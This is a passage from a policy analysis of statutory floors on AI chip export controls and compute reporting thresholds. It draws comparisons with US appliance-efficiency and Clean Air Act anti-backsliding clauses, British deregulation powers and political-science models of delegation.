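Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that the formal vote matters less than the informal review before it. The State Department normally shows planned arms sales to the committees in confidence, 20 to 40 days before the official notice. If a senior member objects, the department usually waits and negotiates. Presidents accept this because they want to avoid a public fight and because Congress might otherwise tighten the law. But the practice is voluntary, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee member's objection.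 Khawam doubts that such cooperation would develop around a chip law that the administration opposed.

At 100 applications a year, the committees would also receive about two notices a week, each with supporting analyses and sometimes a separate assessment from the Director of National Intelligence. A small committee staff could probably examine only the largest sales. Still, BIS would have to tell Congress about a sale before it happened, which it does not have to do now.

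As long as the numerical limits in SAFE Chips and AI OVERWATCH are locked, the president would need a new statute to allow sales of a banned chip. But both bills would put their limits in the 2018 export-control act, which rules out ordinary lawsuits. If BIS granted a licence that the statute required it to refuse, a challenger could cite the words "shall deny" to argue that BIS had acted wholly outside its powers, but would still need to show an injury. An American cloud company whose order arrived late because Nvidia had supplied a Chinese customer might be able to show one.

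The bills also do not prevent BIS from announcing that it will not penalise sellers, as it did with the diffusion rule in May 2025. A chip maker that relied on such a promise would be taking a bigger risk than under the diffusion rule, because the next administration could penalise it for breaking a prohibition that Congress had written.

### Objections from the White House and chip makers

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's main argument for selling chips to China. He argued that if Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and Cambricon, which will use the money to improve. He considered it better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips, with the US Treasury collecting a 25% tariff on each sale. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has similarly argued that a ban would surrender the market to Chinese rivals. He has also called fears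 about military use overblown, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

The sponsors reply that a shortage of computing power is what mainly holds back China's AI companies. Khawam calculates that the January rule, which caps sales of each chip to China at half its American sales, could allow China to buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. He says analysts expected Chinese factories to produce about half that amount in 2026. Mast accused Huang and his "paid minions" of trying to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent".

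China's behaviour complicates both arguments. Its government told companies to hold off buying the H20 and then the H200, partly to protect domestic chip makers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, states that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from there. A policy meant to keep China dependent on American chips does little if China declines to buy them. A ban would also cost Nvidia less now than seemed likely a year earlier, though that could change with the next generation of chips.

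Sacks also objected on constitutional grounds. When someone on social media described AI OVERWATCH as an attack on the president's authority, he replied "Correct". Khawam thinks this objection is weak, and he is right. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls chip exports only because Congress delegated that power to him. Congress has taken back some of that power before, in the defence act for 1999, which moved control of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department after concern about technology reaching China.

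In January, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar, cruder versions of the objection to the bill within two days, two of them with the same typing error. The bill would only let Congress block licences, not grant them, but several of the influencers claimed that it would let the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "greenlight" chip sales to China. Nobody has shown who organised the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to them.

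Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who leads the bill in the Senate, has tried to present it as support for the president. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says that the bill codifies Trump's restrictions. This is fair for the most advanced chips, because BIS already presumed that it would refuse licences above 21,000 TPP. But Trump could drop that presumption in a day, as he did for the H200. The bill would prevent that, which is the purpose of codifying the restriction, so the White House had reason to object even to a bill that matched its current policy.

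### From the defence bill of 2025 to that of 2026

Most of these proposals would struggle to pass alone, because a president who opposes them can veto them. They could instead be added to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a president who vetoes it also holds up military policy. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has happened inside these bills.

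Attempts in Congress to stop the executive loosening AI limits do not always succeed. In 2025 the Senate's defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling to China. The White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators dropped it from the final text, which Trump signed that December.

Sponsors tried again in 2026 with a larger coalition. Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced AI OVERWATCH in the Senate on 30 April with four co-sponsors, two from each party, according to FDD Action. In July senators added it and two related measures to their defence bill, and Beijing denounced the step as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions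 (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). As late as 17 November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that Congress should keep measures harmful to the chip industry out of the bill.

The two companion measures would restrain the executive less. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them, such as location checks or regular inventories. Under the June text published by the House Rules Committee, the Commerce Secretary could waive any of the Act's requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The Secretary would have to find that the requirement hurt American competitiveness, that it conflicted with national security and that other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign competition. Since courts could not ordinarily review those findings, a new government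 could waive the law's requirements almost as easily as it could undo a regulation.

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make advanced chips. According to another amendment from the House Rules Committee, it would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls, and would extend American controls to their exports if they did not. The Secretary could postpone the main deadline once, by at most 60 days. If an ally adopted its own controls and later weakened them, the United States would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days. This is a kind of anti-backsliding clause, but for foreign governments rather than the Commerce Department. The section would expire after five years.

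On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. At a hearing the same day, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?"

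The agreed version would bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which BIS had restricted by regulation two weeks earlier. Both chambers still had to pass the final bill, and Trump could veto it.

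### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They did not win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so any chip bill that Trump opposes will still need many Republican votes to become law.

Those votes looked easier to find by late November. After the scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, many Republicans signalled support for tighter controls, and Talking Points Memo described a veto-proof majority as possible. Congress has overridden Trump on a defence bill before, after he vetoed one in December 2020. The House voted 322 to 87 to override, and the Senate 81 to 13.

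The elections also make failure less damaging for the sponsors. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. But Warren, who backs all three chip measures, is expected to chair the Banking Committee in the new Congress. Kevin Cramer, a Republican member, told Politico that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and several of his colleagues would pursue Nvidia even if Trump's pressure reduced his party's interest. Republicans who wanted to influence the text therefore had a reason to settle in December.

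If the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law, Warren's committee would also receive the licence notices. She could call hearings and ask Commerce to hold back a sale, and the new majorities could pass resolutions of disapproval more easily than the old ones. They would still need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto.

The new Congress may also have to revisit the ban on Blackwell chips sooner than the ban's supporters would like. If the 18 months run from enactment in late December 2026, they end in June 2028. Trump would then have about seven months left in his term, and his Commerce Department could loosen the limit before the next president took office.

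## Older laws that forbid weakening a standard, and their test since 2025

The ban on Blackwell chips in the 2026 defence bill would bind the Commerce Department for at least 18 months. A law Congress passed in 1987 is permanent. It lets the Energy Department tighten minimum efficiency standards for household appliances but not weaken them. Several administrations have since looked for ways around this anti-backsliding clause, so it offers unusually good evidence on whether a statutory floor holds when the executive opposes it.

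### The clause of 1987

Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in 1975, after the 1973 oil embargo. The act relied at first on labels and voluntary targets. In 1978 Congress told the Energy Department to set binding standards, but in 1983 the department decided that none of the nine priority products needed one. An appeals court rejected that decision in 1985. Environmentalists and appliance makers then negotiated a compromise, which became law in 1987 and spared manufacturers a growing patchwork of state standards.

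Congress wrote the first national standards into the act and gave the department deadlines for considering stricter ones. It also added the anti-backsliding clause, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), which bars the Secretary of Energy from prescribing "any amended standard" that raises a covered product's maximum energy use or lowers its minimum required efficiency. The clause now also protects water-use limits for showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals.

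A simple statutory floor stays where the legislature set it, even if an agency adopts a stricter standard. If an act capped an AI threshold at 10^26 operations and an agency lowered the threshold to 10^25, the agency could later raise it back to 10^26. Under a clause like the one for appliances, the agency would have to keep the threshold at 10^25 or lower it further.

### From 13 to 12 and back

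An air conditioner's seasonal energy efficiency ratio is the cooling it provides over a season divided by the electricity it uses. In 1987 Congress set the minimum ratio for the main type at 10. The Department of Energy was supposed to decide by 1994 whether to raise it, but didn't publish a new minimum of 13 until 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush took office. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply. For the same cooling, a unit rated 13 uses 77% of the electricity that a unit rated 10 uses, and a unit rated 12 uses 83%.

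On 2 February, Bush's Energy Department postponed the rule's formal effective date from 21 February to April, citing the new administration's freeze memorandum. In April it suspended the rule indefinitely while it reconsidered the standard at the request of the manufacturers' trade association. In May 2002 it replaced the standard of 13 with 12. It also issued a definition under which the clause protected a standard only after its effective date had passed and the department had finished any reconsideration, which meant the clause had never protected the standard of 13.

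Environmental and consumer groups and ten states challenged the change. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), two Second Circuit judges restored the standard of 13. They held that the department cannot weaken a standard once it has published it as a final rule in the *Federal Register*.

The judges reached that answer by reading the clause with the rest of the section. Congress had set the department's deadlines by date of publication. Publication was the last step in making a standard, and manufacturers' time to comply ran from it. The statute never mentioned the formal effective date that the department had postponed.

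The ban on weakening a standard also had to apply before manufacturers were required to comply. For heat pumps, Congress had planned for publication of a standard in 1994, another review by 2001 and compliance in 2002. If the ban had begun only with compliance, the department could have used the 2001 review to cancel a standard published seven years earlier.

The court's main objection was that the department's definition let it decide when a limit on its own discretion began. The ban on weakening a standard would have depended on two events, both controlled by the department. The department could have put off the ban forever by suspending the standard or by opening one reconsideration after another. The same objection applies to any law that forbids weakening a standard. The court also rejected the department's claim to an inherent power to reconsider final rules, because an agency has only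 the powers that Congress gives it.

The department would have lost even under its own definition. It had postponed the effective date in February without taking public comments, and the court did not accept "an emergency of DOE's own making" as an excuse. The postponement was therefore invalid, and the department could not weaken the standard from 21 February 2001 onward.

The standard still took effect on time because the lawsuits took two and a half years and manufacturers had five years to prepare. Every new central air conditioner had to meet the 13 SEER standard by January 2006, according to the Energy Information Administration's *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps*. Carmakers, however, gained about five years from the airbag repeal even though they lost in court. A quarterly reporting duty for AI developers would be more like the airbag rule, because if a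 new government suspended it and a court took two and a half years to restore it, the public would have missed ten reports.

The court left anyone harmed by a new standard one remedy, which is to challenge it in an appeals court within 60 days. When the department complained that there would be no other remedy, the judges replied that this was "precisely what the EPCA [the act] contemplates".

### The arguments for weakening standards in 2025

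On 12 May 2025 the Energy Department announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. The plans included 24 actions on energy and water standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks*, earlier administrations had tried to slow or stop new standards, but none had gone so far in undoing final standards already in force.

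The department offered several arguments that the clause did not prevent it from rescinding standards. In its proposal on external power supplies, it suggested that rescinding a standard might not count as "amending" it. The department also argued that even if it did count, the clause protected only the levels that Congress itself had written, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) explains. Under that reading, the department could undo anything it had added since. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) objects that this could return lighting to requirements from decades ago, before modern bulbs were available.

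The air-conditioner case is a serious problem for this theory, because the Second Circuit struck down the department's standard of 12 even though it was stricter than the minimum of 10 that Congress had set. The department also conceded in that case that the clause would stop it weakening a standard in a new rulemaking, which it now says it can do. A 1987 Senate report does support the department's theory, since it described the floor as the standards "established by the legislation". But the clause itself refers to the "minimum required" efficiency, and a standard that the department has raised is also required. Other appeals courts need not follow the Second Circuit, though since *Loper Bright* they no longer have to defer to the department's reading either.

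Another way to avoid the clause is to argue that the Department of Energy never had power over the product. Congress set standards for "standard-size" clothes washers. In *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), the department tentatively concluded that it could not regulate compact washers, which hold less than 1.6 cubic feet, and proposed to drop their standards. Similarly, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) raised the question of whether the clause covers battery chargers, for which Congress set no minimum. If a court agreed that a standard had been unlawful from the start, the clause would have no valid standard to protect.

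In the washer proposal, the department gave two more reasons, that the standards seemed to make washing take longer and that it had a new policy of eliminating every standard that a statute did not require. It also argued that nobody can legitimately rely on an unlawful regulation, citing *Regents*, the 2020 immigration case. *Regents* is an odd case to cite for this, because Homeland Security lost it partly for ignoring people who relied on a programme it considered illegal.

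In *Louisiana v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2024), the Fifth Circuit doubted that the department could regulate the water use of dishwashers and washing machines at all, since Congress mentioned only showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could help the department withdraw water standards. It would not help the department withdraw the energy standards for the same machines.

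Some of the strongest objections came from industry. The home appliance makers' association warned of "millions of dollars in stranded investments", and plumbing manufacturers feared competition from foreign rivals that already made taps with higher flow rates, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Zero Based Regulating NOPR Comments* (2026). These companies had already paid to redesign their products. AI developers that only had to file reports would lose much less if the rule were repealed.

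States and cities opposed the proposals for 16 categories of appliance, Beveridge & Diamond reported. If the department removed a product's standard completely, states could set their own. But federal law would still block them if the department only went back to an older federal standard, as the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* (2026) points out. New York, Vermont, Colorado and Hawaii passed laws during Trump's first term to preserve federal standards as state standards.

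### What had changed by autumn 2026

The department has made little progress by itself. Congress or a court removed most of the standards that have fallen since 2025.

| Who acted | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Finished 2 of its 24 actions by August 2026 | Narrowed what the rules cover, but lowered no efficiency number |
| Congress and the president | Disapproved three recent rules in 2025 | Cancelled stricter standards for gas tankless water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators |
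| Supreme Court | Sent back a ruling on furnaces and commercial water heaters in June 2026 | Standards remain in force for now |
| Appeals court in New Orleans | Struck down standards for stoves and ovens in August 2026 | Department must reconsider them |

The 22 unfinished actions do not prove that the clause works. The Department of Energy has said it typically needs at least three years to revise a standard, so it might simply be slow. In May 2026 it still listed its plan for power supplies as a proposal.

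A decision the department made that same month is better evidence. Trump had ordered it to give its regulations expiry dates where the law allowed. When it proposed dates for a set of regulations, it left out the efficiency standards and asked for comments on the effects of the clause. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for the standards, concluded that the department had found no lawful way to let them expire. That is an opponent's interpretation, but it fits what the department did.

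In July the department proposed to adopt a future standard only if it would cut a product's energy use by 10% or save 2 quads over 30 years. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, roughly 1% of what the United States uses in a year. The Congressional Research Service found that an older threshold of 0.3 quads would have stopped 14 of the 26 rulemakings from 2013 to 2017, although those 14 produced only 8% of the energy savings. The anti-backsliding clause cannot prevent such a threshold, because it does not require the department to tighten standards.

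The change would be easy to undo, although the Department of Energy promised in *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) that it would be permanent. Trump's first administration adopted the 0.3-quad threshold in 2020, and Biden's dropped it in 2021 before anyone had applied it. The appliance makers' association supported the new proposal but complained that such procedural rules change "from administration to administration", Facilities Dive reported.

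The furnace case shows how a government can use the route that the air-conditioner ruling left open. In 2023 Biden's department set standards that only condensing appliances can meet. These appliances capture more heat from the exhaust but often need new venting. Gas associations sued, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the standards two to one in November 2025. By the time the associations reached the Supreme Court, the government had changed sides. It told the justices that the standards "rest on a legal error" (Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*). On 8 June the Court told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of the government's new position.

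If the appeals court now strikes down the standards, the Energy Secretary will not have "prescribed" anything weaker, and the clause will not apply. But the government can use this route only when a lawsuit is pending, and the deadline for suing is 60 days after a standard is published. Only about a dozen disputes over appliance standards have reached federal courts in four decades, according to Neustater, Welling and Mann (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards*. Most standards are therefore too old to be removed this way.

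The court in New Orleans voided the stove standards because Biden's department had improperly bypassed public comment, KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* reported. The panel ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 rulemaking, according to *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances* (Farah, 2026). An anti-backsliding clause gives a government a reason to publish a strict standard before it leaves office, but a court can still remove the standard if officials hurry and make a procedural mistake.

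Congress could also remove the ban on weakening standards. In February 2026 the House passed H.R. 4626, which would let the Secretary revoke standards and end the duty to review each one every six years. The bill went to a Senate committee and will expire on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### A clean-air clause that protects the duties

Section 172(e) of the Clean Air Act instead allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to relax a national air-quality standard. But areas that had not yet met the old standard must then have pollution controls "not less stringent" than those that applied before.

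In 1997 the EPA replaced its ozone standard, which measured pollution over one hour, with one that measured it over eight. Its 2004 rules for the change dropped some of the controls tied to the old standard. The new standard was stricter overall, so the clause on weakened standards did not literally apply. The EPA accepted that Congress would have wanted the same protection anyway, but it read "controls" narrowly.

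In *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the EPA had dropped too many controls. Those it had to keep included permit requirements for new factories and fees for large polluters in areas that missed their deadlines. In 2009, the same court found that the second part of the EPA's rules also breached the clause.

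This design would suit AI better than a simple ban on raising a numerical threshold. Training compute may stop being a useful measure, and the 2026 executive order has already replaced it with a test of hacking ability. If a statute only forbade an agency to raise the compute threshold, the agency could switch to another measure that exempted most developers. A clause modelled on the Clean Air Act would let the agency change the measure but require it to keep the duties of developers already covered. The clause would need to state which duties count, since a dispute over the meaning of "controls" delayed the EPA for years.

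### Britain's two kinds of lock

Britain has let ministers deregulate by order since the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994. A minister could amend or repeal part of an Act of Parliament that burdened business, without a new Act, as long as this did not remove "any necessary protection". The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 kept that condition and added others, including that the change must be proportionate and strike a fair balance between the public interest and the people it harms. The government strengthened the safeguards after critics called the first draft of the 2006 bill the "Abolition of Parliament Bill".

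The minister judges whether the conditions are met, so a court would usually ask only whether that judgement was lawful and reasonable. Parliament provides the stronger check. The minister must consult the people affected and explain the proposal, and a committee in either House can block a draft order unless the House overrules it.

Section 14 of the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 imposed the opposite restriction, against making regulation more burdensome. The Conservative government of the time wanted to clear away regulations that Britain had kept after leaving the European Union. The act let ministers revoke or replace many of them by regulation, but only if they considered that the overall effect in each subject area did not increase the regulatory burden. "Burden" included financial costs, administrative inconvenience and obstacles to innovation or profitability. Ministers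 could therefore use the power to weaken protection.

Labour inherited the power in July 2024, and it expired on 23 June 2026. The restriction applied only to section 14, so Labour could still tighten rules under other laws or ask Parliament for new ones. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, for instance, gave ministers power over product safety without the same test. A British government with a Commons majority can usually pass such an act. In the United States, a president who inherited a similar ban on stricter AI thresholds would need both chambers of Congress to vote to remove it.

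### Ways round a floor

Officials can often avoid a minimum standard by changing what it covers. Federal law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons a minute, and that limit did not change as successive administrations redefined "showerhead." Under the Obama administration's reading, all the nozzles in one fixture shared the 2.5 gallons. In 2020 Trump's Energy Department decided that each nozzle was a separate showerhead, so a fixture with three could use 7.5 gallons. Biden's department reversed this in 2021. In April 2025 Trump ordered the department to repeal the 2021 definition, and declared public comment unnecessary because he was ordering the repeal.

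Trump's first administration also created a new class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour, and left that class without any standard. Biden's Energy Department abolished the class in 2022. In the *Louisiana* case, the Fifth Circuit found that decision arbitrary, partly because it doubted that the department had the power to regulate dishwashers' water use. A redefinition that avoids a minimum standard can therefore become hard to reverse.

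A new government can delay a standard most effectively before it locks, and since the air-conditioner ruling it has had a reason to keep finished standards out of the *Federal Register*. Obama's Energy Department signed four standards in 2016 but had not published them when Trump took office, and Trump's department then held them back. California and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued. A court ordered publication, and the standards appeared in January 2020. In 2025 the department withdrew a rule on electric motors that manufacturers and utilities supported. Andrew deLaski, who campaigns for efficiency standards, asked Utility Dive, "When is a rule final?" A legislature could prevent some of these disputes by making a standard lock when the agency signs it.

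Non-enforcement is harder to document when a government does not announce it. Beveridge & Diamond found no public evidence that Trump's second administration had begun any enforcement action under the appliance law in its first fourteen months. The department did sue Friedrich, an air-conditioner maker, on 3 March 2026 to collect a penalty. The department usually settles, so some cases may have ended privately. It can seek $575 per violation but sometimes accepts well under a tenth of the maximum, according to Neustater and colleagues. An administration that wanted to be lenient with manufacturers could accept smaller penalties without changing a rule.

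Waivers leave a standard in place but exempt particular companies from it. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic pollution for up to two years at a time, if the technology to meet them is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. In April 2025 Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired power plants from the EPA's stricter 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic metals.

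Staff cuts can stop a programme that the law still requires. Coal miners have a legal right to free X-ray screening for black lung disease. In April 2025 the health department laid off the people who ran the screening, which stopped the work. A West Virginia miner sued, and in May a federal judge ordered the department to restore the programme. The miner had a specific statutory right and a clear personal injury, which someone objecting to cuts in an office that reads AI developers' confidential reports would probably lack.

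Congress can override any ban on weakening a standard by passing a later statute, as it did when it cancelled three efficiency standards in 2025. It can also leave a standard in the law and forbid officials to spend money on it. From 2012, it did this to standards for traditional light bulbs in successive annual spending acts, which let the sponsors avoid a separate vote on repeal.

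## Arguments for and against fixing a minimum, and which designs would have worked

Congress can repeal a ban on weakening a standard, so such a ban restrains only the executive. Supporters of a minimum for AI thresholds have to show that this restraint justifies the loss of flexibility. They argue that a later government may not share the aims of the majority that passed the law, that companies need stable rules, and that serious harm may happen before anyone can restore a dropped rule.

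### Why a majority might tie its successors' hands

Political scientists distinguish two ways policy can move away from what a law's authors wanted. In bureaucratic drift, the agency that carries out the law pursues its own aims. In coalitional drift, new politicians win power and steer the agency elsewhere. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treated an agency's procedures as an advance agreement between legislators and the president that stops each from taking advantage of the others later. In a commentary published with it, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that measures against one kind of drift can worsen the other, because an agency that Congress controls tightly will follow the next majority as readily as the current one.

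*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that new executives often try to prove their ability by undoing their predecessors' work. The political scientist Terry Moe later argued that the winners of a political fight protect the agency they create with detailed statutes, limits on political oversight and a larger role for courts, because the next winners can legally dismantle it. This protection works in the United States, where new laws are hard to pass, but works poorly in a parliamentary system, where a new majority can repeal it. Moe also thought such protection produced badly designed agencies, since the winners choose rules that they would reject if they only wanted the agency to do its job well.

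De Figueiredo added that a party's incentive to protect its programmes depends on how likely it is to lose power. In his model, two parties compete for office repeatedly, and the one in power can dismantle its opponent's programmes or leave them alone. Each may leave them alone because it expects to lose some day and wants the same treatment in return. This bargain is easier to keep when elections are close, because a party that expects to win nine times out of ten has little reason to fear retaliation. When one party is that dominant, only the party likely to lose protects its programmes.

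The parties showed no restraint over AI thresholds in 2025, even though American presidential elections are close. Biden's officials had not protected the thresholds either, and they had no realistic way to do so because Democrats lacked a House majority.

The theory also fits these thresholds badly because it concerns laws passed by a legislative majority. Congress never voted for a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations or for the diffusion rule's caps on chips. One president's officials chose the numbers and another's dropped them. No one could accuse a later president of betraying Congress's wishes unless Congress had first adopted a number, or at least a duty.

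Congress can also protect a policy by making the agency act quickly. *A Race for the Regs* argues that when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, lawmakers set deadlines for regulations so that agencies finish them before an election changes who is in charge. No statute set a deadline for BIS's reporting rule, which was still unfinished when Biden left office.

### Voters and later Congresses

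Opponents of a floor can reply that voters sometimes choose the reversal. Trump promised during his campaign to repeal the 2023 order, and he won. Stephenson (2008) sets out the general argument that agencies make political choices, that those choices should reflect what electoral majorities want, and that elected politicians respond to majorities better than appointed officials do. He disputes its conclusion because a president is usually to the left or right of the typical voter, so an agency that fully follows each new president can end up further from majority opinion than one with some protection from presidential control.

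The democratic objection also applies to the diffusion rule. The Biden administration published it ten weeks after losing the election, so voters had no chance to judge it. An automatic floor would have locked in a rule made by a government that had just lost.

A floor that Congress enacts is easier to defend, because voters also elect Congress. In January 2025 Trump's party controlled both chambers and could have put a repeal to a vote, but it would have needed some Democratic support in the Senate to pass it. A floor can therefore survive for years after a majority has turned against it.

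Some critics might call a statutory minimum entrenchment and object that no Congress can bind the next. The Supreme Court endorsed that principle in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932). It would defeat a law requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal an AI threshold, but a later Congress can repeal an ordinary minimum by the same procedure that created it. A stronger, practical objection is that a party with a brief majority has more reason to pass an extreme version of a law if it will be hard to repeal.

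### What stability and prevention are worth

Companies complain about unstable policy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in June that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and that his administration's plan to vet AI models had left some companies longing for Biden-style regulation.

But a floor would have given the companies little of the stability they wanted, because it limits how lenient a government can become, and their trouble came from a government that suddenly became stricter. It would not have helped Anthropic when the Commerce Department forced two of the company's models offline that month. A number that the executive could neither raise nor lower would be more predictable, but it would also prevent the executive from tightening the rules when that was justified.

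The stronger argument for a minimum is that some harm is hard or impossible to reverse. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, and chips are hard to get back once they reach a buyer. A government that drops a reporting duty may not learn what it missed until something goes wrong. By August 2026, the administration that ended mandatory reporting was asking companies for voluntary previews of powerful models.

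A mistaken restriction can also cause lasting damage, so its cost matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reporting duty costs the industry $10 million a year and could help prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The duty is worth its cost if it has more than a one in 1,000 chance each year of preventing the disaster. A cap on chip exports that costs $5 billion a year in lost sales would need a chance of more than one in two, and foreign customers who switch to Huawei may never return. A floor is therefore much easier to justify for reporting than for the diffusion rule's caps.

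### Delegation in a changing world

Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, explain why legislators often prefer to leave an agency free. In their model, the effects of a law change even though its text does not. A law that produces outcome *s* today will produce either *s* + γ or *s* − γ in the next period, with equal probability. A legislator who wants outcome *l* suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between *l* and the actual outcome. Over two periods, her expected loss from a fixed law is:

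2(*s* − *l*)² + γ²

Now suppose the legislature lets an agency adjust the policy. The agency always steers back to the outcome it prefers, *a*, so her loss is:

2(*a* − *l*)²

Delegation removes γ², the loss from unpredictable change. Every legislator bears the same loss, so members who disagree about policy can still agree to delegate. Each accepts an agency whose aims differ somewhat from her own in return for steadier results. They cannot easily take the power back, because the voting rules that made the law hard to update also protect the agency.

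The model also covers one-sided limits, such as a floor. Suppose a higher policy number means a looser rule, as with compute thresholds, and the agency wants to keep the outcome at 1.5. If a change in the world makes the outcome 0.5 stricter, the agency has to raise its number from 1.5 to 2 to compensate. In Callander and Krehbiel's worked example, the legislature would cap the number at about 1.63. The agency could then compensate only partly, and the outcome would fall to about 1.13, stricter than it intended. Legislators who favour strictness propose the cap for that reason, even though an agency without the cap would keep outcomes steadier.

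However, the agency in this model wants the same thing in both periods, so the model leaves out the danger that a floor is meant to prevent. To add it, suppose an election moves the agency's preferred outcome up or down by δ, with equal probability. The expected loss from delegation becomes 2(*a* − *l*)² + δ². If the agency initially prefers the current outcome (*a* = *s*), delegation is better than a fixed law only when δ is smaller than γ.

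Congress should let the executive set a threshold if changing circumstances are likely to move the right number more than disagreement between governments would, and fix it in statute if the disagreement matters more. For AI, both the change and the disagreement are large. Training compute grows quickly, but revoking a reporting duty has the same effect as raising its threshold to infinity, and Trump did that in a day. No change in technology over a single presidential term would justify an increase that large.

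### How algorithmic progress affects a fixed number

The table shows what happens to a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations if, each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third and the largest training runs grow fourfold. It assumes that when the threshold takes effect, the most dangerous ability requires exactly 10^26 operations and the largest run uses the same number.

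| Years after the law passes | Compute needed for the same ability | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^28 |

After four years the threshold is about 80 times too high to catch every model with the original ability and about 260 times too low to single out the largest model. A regulator would lower it to address a fixed level of danger, or raise it to cover only the leading developers.

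A floor lets an agency lower the threshold but not raise it, so the objection that fixed numbers go out of date applies only when the threshold ought to rise. Heim and Koessler expect a threshold chosen out of caution to rise as regulators learn which models are dangerous, and think governments should be able to withdraw precautions that prove unnecessary.

As an alternative, Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that adjusts automatically. A law could set it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. If that model took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise to 2 × 10^26 when someone trained a model with four times as much compute. No official would have to make the adjustment, so a new government could not misuse it. But the threshold would keep rising even if smaller models became dangerous, so they would still let regulators override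 the formula.

Congress can replace an outdated number. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, which models policies that fit worse as the world changes, argues that this decay contradicts the usual account of legislative gridlock. If a threshold served neither party's purposes, both would have a reason to vote for a new one. They might still take several years to agree, and the table suggests that four years is a long time for a compute threshold.

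### What AI policy writers recommend

No prominent writer on compute thresholds appears to have proposed a one-way floor. Most ask for thresholds that regulators can easily change. Heim and Koessler recommended checking the 2023 order's thresholds at least every couple of months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the limits of compute-based rules and advises governments to periodically revisit which technologies they control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticises the EU's threshold as static and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it regularly.

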